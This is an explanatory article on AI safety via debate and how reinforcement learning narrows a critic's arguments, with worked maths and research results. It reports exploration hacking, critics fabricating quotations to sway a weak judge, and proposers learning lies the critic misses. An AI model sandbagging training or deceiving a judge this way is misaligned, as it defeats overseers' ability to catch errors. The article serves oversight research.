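# Entropy collapse and loss of argument diversity when AI debaters are trained by reinforcement learning

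## How debate training works and why it depends on what debaters try

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers. Two systems argue before a judge, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its attempts, rewards the one that persuades the judge. The hope is that lies will lose because an opponent gains by exposing them. But reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a language model's output on a few responses. Researchers call the extreme case entropy collapse, because entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. A debater that narrows in this way may stop using whole kinds of argument, and a lie that only those arguments would expose could then go unchallenged.

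### The debate game

Ordinary training with human feedback needs a person who can either demonstrate the right behaviour or recognise it. Someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it landed one, but the same person could neither write nor check a proof of several thousand pages. To address this limit, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second system should point out flaws in the first system's answer, that the first should reply, and that the exchange should continue until the dispute comes down to something a person can check.

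In debate training, two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may even defend the same one. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

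Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, the season and every other destination, but the debate follows only one line through that tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. An amateur who could not assess a single move can still count the score at the end, and that one game is evidence about the whole tree of possible games, though it is very little evidence unless the players are strong.

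The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, while a liar has to keep the whole story consistent. People at OpenAI tried this informally with a photograph that two players could see and the judge could not. In one example, the honest player says the animal is a cat and the liar says it is a dog. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar calls the green spot a blade of grass and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues left formal tests for later. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

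They also gave a mathematical analogy. Replace the human judge with a fast program H that reads the statements and outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". If one system answers alone, it succeeds on a question q whenever some statement x convinces the program:

∃x H(q, x) = 1

Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Now x has to hold up against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge alone could solve only the problems that a fast program can solve.

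The most important part of that formula is ∀y. A false x fails because some reply refutes it, and an optimal opponent always finds that reply. A trained opponent samples its reply from a probability distribution. If the distribution puts almost no probability on the one reply that refutes x, then x survives every reply the opponent is likely to give.

### Optimal play and trained play

The experiment in the 2018 paper does not bear on this gap because neither player was a trained model. Two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. The players chose each move by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six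 pixels, and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. The result is evidence about near-optimal play in a very small game.

A case for debate training therefore needs two claims, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. The first is that debaters give mostly correct answers at equilibrium, where neither debater could score better by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the training run has brought the debaters close to such an equilibrium.

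Obfuscated arguments are a known difficulty for the claim about the game. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation, so even a critic with the widest possible repertoire would fail against it. Buhl and colleagues hope to address this with newer debate rules designed to make such arguments lose.

Buhl and colleagues offer less support for the claim about training. A run can settle at a point where no small change helps either debater, even though a very different strategy would score higher, and they say they have no good evidence against this. They worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, and they know of no reliable way to rule it out. However, a critic may also miss a good argument without any such motive, simply because it hardly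 ever produces that argument.

Irving and colleagues had already described one way this could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest, and with no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. OpenAI's public announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also cautioned about self-play, in which a model's opponent is itself or another model training alongside it. Self-play had worked well for Go, but no theory guaranteed that it would reach optimal play or correct statements in debate.

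### Proposer, critic and judge

Much recent work gives the two debaters different jobs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a version in which a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a judge rules on the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in a similar game on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model rather than a person supplies the score. Training changes a model's policy, which is the probability distribution over outputs that the model gives for each input. Here a single policy played both roles under different prompts. The judge, a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout, voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward r was the share of votes in its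 favour, and the critic received 1 − r, so the critic's reward rose with the share of votes against the solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

The outcome then depends on how the judge responds to the critic. Elasky and colleagues, who ran debates without training the debaters, found that a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and where the judge checked the objection instead of summarising it. Debate may help human judges more than model judges, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports no comparable gain for weaker model judges in most settings. A critic can therefore make the right argument and still lose, but if it never makes that argument, the judge has to find the flaw unaided.

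### Four attacks on a false solution

Debaters might be asked how many positive integers n up to 100 make n² − 1 divisible by 24. This is true exactly when n is neither even nor a multiple of 3. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers and 33 multiples of 3. Subtracting both removes the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so they must be added back once, which gives 100 − 50 − 33 + 16 = 33. A proposer might make any of these mistakes.

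| False solution | Answer | Attack that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the numbers of the form 6k + 1 and forgets those of the form 6k + 5 | 17 | Skipped case: 5² − 1 = 24 |
| Sets up the right sum and adds it up wrongly | 23 | Arithmetic slip: the sum is 33 |
| Counts negative integers as well | 66 | Misread question: n must be positive |
| Applies Fermat's little theorem to every odd n, and concludes that n² − 1 is always divisible by 3 | 50 | Misused theorem: it excludes multiples of 3, and 3² − 1 = 8 |

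Each attack works against a whole class of lies. A critic that habitually looks for missing cases will catch false solutions to many problems, but it will find nothing wrong with the working that leads to 66. Three of the attacks roughly match what Kenton and colleagues saw their critics do: point to skipped steps, quibble over the wording of a problem and catch transcription mistakes.

The division is not strict. A critic that solved the problem from scratch would see that all four answers are wrong, but the judge would then have to compare two rival derivations. Kenton and colleagues note that deriving an answer independently is much harder than confirming one local error. A critic is therefore useful in practice largely because it names the flaw.

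### One training step

In the scheme Kenton and colleagues used, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several independent responses at that turn. Each response leads to one complete debate, or rollout. Suppose the proposer has answered 17, and the program picks the critic's turn and samples four critiques.

The next thing to compute is each critique's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

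Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Here G is the number of samples and rᵢ is the critic's reward for critique i. The following example uses invented votes.

| Sampled critique | Votes for the critic | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Arithmetic slip, in other words | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Skipped case | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Misread question | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.25 |

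Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, but the usual update in methods of this kind moves the model's weights in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where x is the debate so far, yᵢ is a sampled critique and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives it. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in the weights that makes yᵢ more likely. A positive advantage pushes that way and a negative one pushes back. After this step the critic is more likely to look for a skipped case the next time it sees a similar solution.

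The misused-theorem attack has no row in the table because the critic did not produce it. The judge therefore did not score it, and the sum contains no term for it. Its probability can still change, because the probabilities of all possible critiques add up to one and the same weights produce all of them. But that change is not based on any verdict about the argument.

Now suppose the proposer answers 50, a wrong answer that only the misused-theorem attack exposes, and the critic produces four critiques of the same three kinds as before. If none of them persuades the judge, all four rewards are 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the critic learns nothing from the step. The misused-theorem attack would have won, but the run has no record of it because the critic didn't try it.

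The proposer's training depends even more directly on the critic's habits. When the program picks the proposer's turn, it samples several solutions and follows each with a single critique. Suppose one solution answers 33 and another answers 50. If neither critique identifies an error, both solutions can receive full marks, and training then doesn't favor the correct one. The proposer learns to avoid 50 only to the extent that the critic tends to use its single critique to attack the theorem.

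Training can still reinforce an argument that has become uncommon, but not one that has almost vanished. If the critic makes an argument with probability p, a group of G independent critiques omits it with probability (1 − p)^G. When p is 1% and G is 8, that probability is about 92%. Over 1,000 such groups, the argument would still appear about 80 times, and it would earn a large advantage each time it succeeded and the other seven critiques failed. If p were one in a million, the expected number of appearances over the same 1,000 groups would be 0.008.

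Suppose the skipped-case attack wins so often early in training that the critic stops using any other. A proposer that answers 17 will then lose every time, but one that answers 23, 50 or 66 may win, because the critic no longer tries the attacks that would expose the flaw and the judge cannot find it alone.

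## What counts as variety in a debater's arguments

A critic that has settled on the skipped-case attack can still word it in many ways, so a count of distinct critiques would show plenty of variety even though they all make the same argument. Researchers have several measures of variety for language models, and these can give very different results for the same critic.

### Counting wordings and counting arguments

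Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is measured in nats. It is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches ln n when n options are equally likely. The effective number of options is exp(H), so 1.39 nats corresponds to four equally likely options.

The result depends on what counts as an option. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position t it has a token entropy:

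Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ln π(v | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the debate so far, y₍<t₎ is the part of the critique already written, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* and call a sharp fall in its value entropy collapse. Researchers usually average this value over positions and samples.

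Output entropy treats each complete critique y as one option:

H(Y | x) = −Σ_y π(y | x) ln π(y | x)

A model picks its tokens one at a time, so its output entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies at each step. A critic can therefore increase its output entropy by writing longer critiques, even if it makes no new arguments.

To count arguments, one has to group the critiques first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for this purpose, although they wanted to know when a model was unsure of an answer. Suppose a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Once the two Paris answers count as one, it drops to 0.33. The same calculation works for argument families, where c is a family and π(c | x) is the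 total probability of all critiques that belong to it:

H(C | x) = −Σ_c π(c | x) ln π(c | x)

This quantity, argument entropy, can move separately from the other two. The table compares two invented critics whose critiques are all 100 tokens long.

| | One argument in 100 equally likely wordings | Four equally likely arguments in one wording each |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.046 nats | 0.014 nats |
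| Output entropy | 4.61 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Effective number of critiques | 100 | 4 |
| Argument entropy | 0 | 1.39 nats |
| Effective number of arguments | 1 | 4 |

The critic with one argument has more than three times the token entropy and output entropy of the other critic, but it can expose only one of the four false solutions to the divisibility problem. The other critic has some chance of exposing each. Output entropy is the sum of argument entropy and the average entropy of the wordings within each argument. In this example, all 4.61 nats of the one-argument critic's output entropy come from wording.

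Real models show similar gaps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) compares token entropy with the entropy of final answers in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one benchmark, a model had a token entropy of 0.087 and an answer entropy of 1.6. On another, the same training method gave 0.065 and 4.9, so answer entropy was higher even though token entropy was lower. This can happen because many small uncertainties about individual tokens add up over a long mathematical solution.

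Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that a model's stories can become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. After one model was trained, its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the meanings of its stories, as represented by a second model, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Variety in wording and meaning can also fall together. In experiments on summarising and following instructions, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that training on human feedback reduced variety in wording, meaning and logical content for a given input. A fall in token entropy is therefore a reason to look for lost arguments, but it cannot establish that any are missing.

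Nobody can list every possible critique, so researchers estimate argument entropy from samples. The simplest method takes each group's share of the samples as its probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method when a model's probabilities are unavailable. Of the four critiques sampled in the training example, two were about an arithmetic slip, one about a skipped case and one about a misread question. The shares are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%, which give an argument entropy of 1.04 nats, or 2.8 effective arguments, compared with four if each text were counted separately.

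### Success over several attempts

Another common measure, pass@k, looks at success instead of spread. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A critic's attempt could count as a success if it contains an argument that refutes the solution. A critic that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%.

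*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats a fall in pass@k, for k above 1, as a sign of lost diversity, and also counts the distinct answers among k samples. These measures can disagree, because a model that always gives the one right answer has a perfect pass@k but no variety.

The connection between pass@k and variety appears when pass@k is averaged over many questions. Suppose one model answers every question correctly half the time, while another always answers half of the questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@8 is 99.6%, while the second's is still 50%. So a training method can leave average pass@1 unchanged, or even improve it, while making the model unable to answer some questions it could sometimes answer before.

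In a debate the critic usually gets one attempt, so pass@1 determines how often it misses the right objection to a false solution. Larger values of k matter during training, because an argument can be rewarded only if it is sampled. If the program samples eight critiques, pass@8 is the chance that at least one of them makes the needed argument.

### Variety within a question and across questions

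A critic might make the same objection every time it sees a particular solution and still make a different objection to each solution. Kirk and colleagues measured the two kinds of variety separately. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and used a score D that rises as a set of outputs becomes more varied:

Within inputs = (1/N) Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

Across inputs = D(one output from each of the N inputs)

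Oᵢ is the set of outputs for input i. Training on human feedback substantially reduced variety among outputs for the same input and, to a lesser extent, variety among outputs for different inputs.

With entropy as the score, an exact identity links the two:

H(C) = H(C | X) + I(C; X)

H(C) is the argument entropy pooled over all solutions, and H(C | X) is the argument entropy for a single solution, averaged over solutions. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the choice of argument depends on the solution. The critics below face the false answers 17, 23, 66 and 50 equally often.

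| Critic's habit | Within a solution | Across solutions | Chance of the right attack on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims a skipped case | 0 | 0 | 100% on 17, 0% on the rest |
| Picks one of the four attacks at random | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats | 25% on each |
| Picks the right attack for each answer | 0 | 1.39 nats | 100% on each |
| Picks a different but wrong attack for each answer | 0 | 1.39 nats | 0% on each |

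The best and worst critics in the table have the same entropies, and neither has any variety within a solution. Low argument entropy on a question can mean that training has taught the critic which objection applies, or that it has fixed the critic on one that doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives an example from mathematics. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never solved, and on the harder questions the model often settled on a wrong answer.

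Some researchers therefore measure variety only among good outputs. Karouzos and colleagues compare the variety of all sampled answers with the variety of the correct ones, and attribute the difference to the variety of errors. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes counting semantic variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. A version for debaters would count only sound objections, which would rule out the worst critic in the table.

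Someone would then have to decide which objections were sound. The judge's votes are an unreliable guide, because a judge can accept an invented flaw. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution and the judge was easily swayed. Counting every winning objection would have included those inventions in the critic's repertoire.

### Rare arguments and impossible ones

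A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so training can make an argument rare but not impossible. The sampling method can still exclude it. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, and narrowed these further to the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability. Under such settings, a critique that needs an excluded token has zero probability, even though the model could produce it under looser settings.

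Researchers call the set of outputs with non-zero probability the model's support, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes a "net support loss" after reasoning training. A finite experiment can only show that an output has stopped appearing in the samples, not that its probability is zero. If an argument never appears in 32 independent critiques, its true probability could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. With 256 critiques, the limit is about 1.2%. A training run may sample thousands of critiques, so it could still produce and reward an argument that a small test missed.

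Entropy also changes little when a debater loses a rare argument. Suppose a critic uses each of three attacks 33% of the time and the misused-theorem attack 1% of the time. Its argument entropy is 1.14 nats. If training reduces that 1% to one in a million, the entropy falls only to 1.10, even though the attack will now almost never be sampled in training and so has little chance of being reinforced.

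Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for semantic entropy to predict whether a model's answers were reliable. So few samples suited their purpose because they cared about the main competing answers, but an argument with a probability of 1% would be absent from 20 critiques about 82% of the time.

### Where one argument family ends

Argument entropy also depends on how the critiques are sorted into families. Merging families either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If the four attacks on the divisibility problem count as one family called "finding a mistake", the second critic's entropy in the first table drops from 1.39 nats to zero without any change in the critic's behaviour.

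Kuhn and colleagues grouped short answers by two-way entailment. A small language model judged whether each answer followed from the other in the context of the question, and two answers went into the same group only if both did. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand and found the test 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues later used a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, for the same test, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

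Even with short answers, the right boundary between same and different can depend on the purpose. A model asked when a television service had launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The test put these in separate groups because the year does not imply the day, so the model looked uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the difference probably didn't matter for that question.

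This problem is worse for arguments. One critic of the answer 17 might say that the solution left out 5, and another that it left out 11. Neither objection implies the other in the ordinary sense, so a two-way entailment test would probably count them as different. But both are about the same mistake, which is omitting the numbers of the form 6k + 5.

For mathematical reasoning, Cao and colleagues used a much coarser rule that counted two solutions as having the same meaning if they ended in the same final answer, however different the reasoning. That suits a task where the answer is what matters. Applied to critics, the rule would put every critique that concludes "this solution is wrong" into one family and ignore the differences that debate depends on.

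Embeddings can avoid yes-or-no judgments. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers can then average the distances between texts, or cluster texts that are closer than a chosen cutoff. Karouzos and colleagues also use the Vendi Score, which computes an effective number directly from the similarities. For 16 outputs, it runs from 1, when all are identical, to 16, when none resembles another. It needs no cutoff but still depends on which texts the embedding model places close together. Two objections to the same solution share its numbers and vocabulary, so they may look alike even when they identify different flaws. Two objections that a solution skips a case may look unrelated if one is about geometry and the other is about number theory.

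A model grader can follow a more specific instruction, such as "do these two critiques identify the same error?", but whoever writes the instruction decides what counts as the same error. Kenton and colleagues, who used a partly automated analysis to describe their trained critics, put "skipped steps or unjustified claims" under one heading. This usefully describes the critics' style, but the heading could cover a missing case, a misused theorem and several other errors, so it doesn't show whether the critics had narrowed to fewer kinds of error.

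Long critiques pose another difficulty because each may contain several objections. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) acknowledges that an output might belong to more than one meaning cluster, but follows Kuhn and colleagues in assigning it to one. Farquhar and colleagues split long biographies into factual claims and tested each one. A researcher could likewise split critiques into objections and record how often each appears. Those frequencies may add up to more than 100%, so they no longer form a single distribution with an entropy, but they still show which objections the critic tends to raise.

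The arguments of a critic that always "checks every step" could count as one family, because the method never changes, or as many, because the checks uncover different flaws. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic reasoned privately before writing the critique that the judge read, so a single private method could lead to a wide range of public arguments. It is better to group arguments by flaw than by method, because the judge responds to the flaw that the critique names.

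Checking every step won't catch every error either. It should catch the wrong sum behind 23 and the misused theorem behind 50. But the working that leads to 66 may contain no bad step, because it correctly answers a question about positive and negative integers. Every line of the solution that gives 17 may also be true, if it only counts the numbers of the form 6k + 1. A critic who checks every step would also need to check what the question asked and whether the solution covered every case.

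Counterexamples pose a similar problem, because objections of the same form can reveal different errors. The solution that gives 17 leaves out the number 5, which belongs in the count, while the one that gives 50 wrongly includes 3 and the one that gives 66 wrongly includes −1. These counterexamples reveal, respectively, a missing case, a misused theorem and a misread question. The solution that gives 23 has no such counterexample, since it identifies the right numbers and its only error is in adding up the counts.

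In practice, two objections to the same claim belong to the same family if correcting the flaw behind one also answers the other. For example, if a solution leaves out the numbers of the form 6k + 5, the objections that it misses 5 and that it misses 11 are in the same family, because adding those numbers answers both. An objection to an arithmetic slip elsewhere is in a different family, because it would still stand after that correction. By this test, "check every step" and "give a counterexample" each cover many families.

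The repair test doesn't settle whether a skipped case in number theory and one in geometry are the same kind of argument. For a study of training, that depends partly on what the model learns. An experimenter could reward skipped-case objections in number theory and count how often they appear in geometry. If they become more common there too, it is reasonable to treat them as one family. If they don't, a critic could stop raising the objection in one subject and still raise it in the other.

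### The probability of the needed refutation

The worry about unchallenged lies concerns a narrower quantity than any of these entropies. For a false claim x, let R(x) be the set of argument families that refute it. The relevant probability is

q(x) = Σ_{c ∈ R(x)} π(c | x)

If a critique can contain several objections, q(x) is the probability that it contains at least one from R(x). A false claim may have more than one good refutation, so a critic can stop using some of them and keep q(x) high. A critic with a wide range of arguments can have a q(x) near zero if all of them miss the flaw. A high q(x) doesn't guarantee a win, because the judge still has to accept the objection.

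An average of q(x) over false claims can hide the ones a critic rarely refutes. A critic that always refutes 99 out of 100 false claims and never refutes the last has an average of 99%. But the proposer is also being trained, and it gets more reward for claims that survive criticism, so its errors may become concentrated on the claim the critic misses. The lowest values of q(x), especially for false claims the proposer could learn to make, therefore matter more than the average.

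Researchers could estimate q(x) directly by putting a known flaw into a solution, sampling critiques at several points in training and counting how many mention the flaw. They would need about 300 critiques in a row that don't mention it to conclude with 95% confidence that q(x) was below 1%.

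## Why reward training concentrates on a few outputs

A critic can begin training with several good attacks on a false solution and end with one, even if the judge would have accepted any of them. This happens partly because each update changes the probabilities of common outputs faster than those of rare ones. The training objective can also contribute, because the policy that scores best on it often produces only a few different outputs.

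### Why common winners grow fastest

At each position, a language model gives every possible token a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The same formula can describe a simplified critic that chooses among a few complete critiques, each with its own logit zᵢ. If critique i earns an average reward rᵢ, the critic's expected reward is

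J = Σᵢ πᵢ rᵢ

Training changes each logit in the direction that increases J. Raising zᵢ makes critique i more likely and takes probability from the others, so the effect on J depends on how critique i compares with the average:

∂J/∂zᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − J) = πᵢ Aᵢ

With a learning rate η, one step therefore changes the logit by

Δzᵢ = η πᵢ Aᵢ

The factor πᵢ appears because the program learns only from the critiques it samples. A critique that is twice as likely as another therefore gets twice as many updates. Suppose a critic has three critiques of the same solution, with an average win rate of 55%.

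| Critique | Probability | Win rate | Advantage | Logit change (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 60% | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| Second | 0.3 | 50% | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| Third | 0.2 | 50% | −0.05 | −0.010 |

After one step, the probabilities are about 0.509, 0.294 and 0.197. The first critique's probability keeps rising, but more slowly once it dominates, because the average win rate approaches that critique's win rate.

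Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a rich-get-richer loop. In continuous time, the ratio between two outputs follows

d/dt log(πᵢ / πⱼ) = πᵢ Aᵢ − πⱼ Aⱼ

A rare critique can therefore become less likely relative to a worse one. Suppose one critique has a probability of 50% and wins 60% of the time, another has a probability of 1% and always wins, and the remaining 49% goes to critiques that always lose. The average reward is 0.31. The common critique's logit rises by 0.145η, while the rare critique's rises by only 0.0069η.

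The leader's advance can be reversed when rewards differ, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is irreversible. As the average reward approaches 0.6, the common critique's advantage shrinks to zero while the perfect critique's is still 0.4. With exact updates, the perfect critique would eventually overtake the common one, but a real run has to sample the perfect critique often enough for that to happen.

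### When entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out what such updates do to entropy. For a small step, they give the change as

H(πᵏ⁺¹ | s) − H(πᵏ | s) ≈ −Cov_{a∼πᵏ(·|s)} ( log πᵏ(a | s), zᵏ⁺¹(s, a) − zᵏ(s, a) )

Here k is the training step, s is the input and a is an output, which can be a single token or a whole critique. When the outputs that were already likely tend to have the largest increases in their logits, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

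The formula follows from the effect of one logit on entropy. A small increase in the logit of output a changes entropy at the rate −π(a)(log π(a) + H). Since the average of log π(a) is −H, adding up these effects over all outputs gives minus the covariance. Substituting the softmax update then gives

H(πᵏ⁺¹ | s) − H(πᵏ | s) ≈ −η Cov_{a∼πᵏ(·|s)} ( log πᵏ(a | s), πᵏ(a | s) A(s, a) )

In the three-critique example, the entropy starts at 1.030 nats. With η = 1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0062, and the exact calculation gives 0.0063. If instead the third critique won 60% of the time and the other two won 50%, the formula would predict a rise of about 0.003.

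*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding an output lowers entropy, H, if the output's probability is above exp(−H), and raises entropy if it is below. This threshold equals one divided by the effective number of options. The three critiques amount to 2.8 effective options, so the threshold is 0.36, and only the first critique is above it. A rare critique that keeps winning will raise entropy until its probability crosses the threshold, after which further gains will lower entropy. Entropy can therefore rise early in a run even if the policy ends up narrow.

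The first covariance formula holds for any small change in the logits. The second also assumes that each output has its own independent logit. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) makes the same assumption for tokens and calls it mild, arguing that a training update on one token has little effect on the logits of the others. The assumption is less plausible for whole arguments, because the same weights produce every critique. Training that makes one objection about a skipped case more likely probably makes similar objections more likely too.

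Experiments support the formula fairly well. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and treated each complete response as one output. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's most likely responses were more reliably the good ones. They divided each response's log-probability by its length, so the comparison is mainly about trends.

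*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes between successive checkpoints. The approximation predicted the direction correctly in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%, but the sample excluded failed runs.

### Tokens with positive advantage

An update makes a sampled token with a positive advantage more likely and reduces the total probability of the alternatives. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the effect on entropy as the advantage multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the token and its context, so rewarding a token and penalising it push entropy in opposite directions.

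Most sampled tokens already have high probability. Rewarding them concentrates probability further, while penalising them spreads it out. Jin, Gao and colleagues therefore argue in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each sampled output with others for the same question. One run excluded every token with a negative advantage, and another excluded every token with a positive advantage. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

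| Tokens used | Final token entropy | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative advantages | 0.018 | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 73.5% | 44.3% |

The run without negative advantages ended with almost the same entropy as ordinary training, while the run without positive advantages ended with about fifty times as much. Higher entropy did not improve results on every task, however. On coding and instruction following, the run with the highest entropy had the lowest pass@64.

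The result is about tokens, so it does not directly show which arguments a debater would lose. But it fits the training step described earlier, where only the skipped-case critique had a positive advantage. Rewarding that critique lowers the probability of every other one, including the misused-theorem attack, which the critic never sampled.

Negative advantages do little to bring back an attack that has become rare, even when they raise entropy. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* shows that when training lowers a single logit, the freed probability goes to the other options in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a critic uses three attacks 33% of the time each and a fourth 1% of the time. If training penalises one of the common attacks, the rare one receives only 1/67, or about 1.5%, of the freed probability.

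### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Expected reward is highest when the critic always makes the critique with the best win rate. Many training runs therefore add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, which is often the model before training. The objective becomes

J_β = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

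π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each output starts with its reference probability and receives a multiplier that grows exponentially with its reward. For the three critiques, with win rates of 60%, 50% and 50%, the results are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Effective number of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
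| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 2.75 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 2.15 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.05 |

At β = 0.1, the first critique's lead of ten percentage points multiplies its odds against each of the others by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.02, the same lead multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the optimal critic almost never makes the second or third critique, even though each still wins half the time.

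GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that a loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem researchers set. Better exploration or more computation would then only bring the policy closer to a narrow optimum. They compare any two outputs by their ratio at the optimum:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

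They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. If two outputs were equally likely before training, a reward difference of 0.1 at that setting makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The argument is strongest for weak penalties, since the optimum at β = 1 in the table is almost as varied as the reference model.

Under the same formula, a rare argument becomes as likely as a more common one at the optimum only if its reward is higher by β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. If the rare argument starts at 1% and the common one at 50%, the required difference is 0.39 when β = 0.1 and 0.08 when β = 0.02. If the rare argument starts at one in a million, the required difference is 1.31 when β = 0.1, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. A strong penalty thus keeps weaker arguments from disappearing, but it also limits how common a rare argument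 can become when it wins more often.

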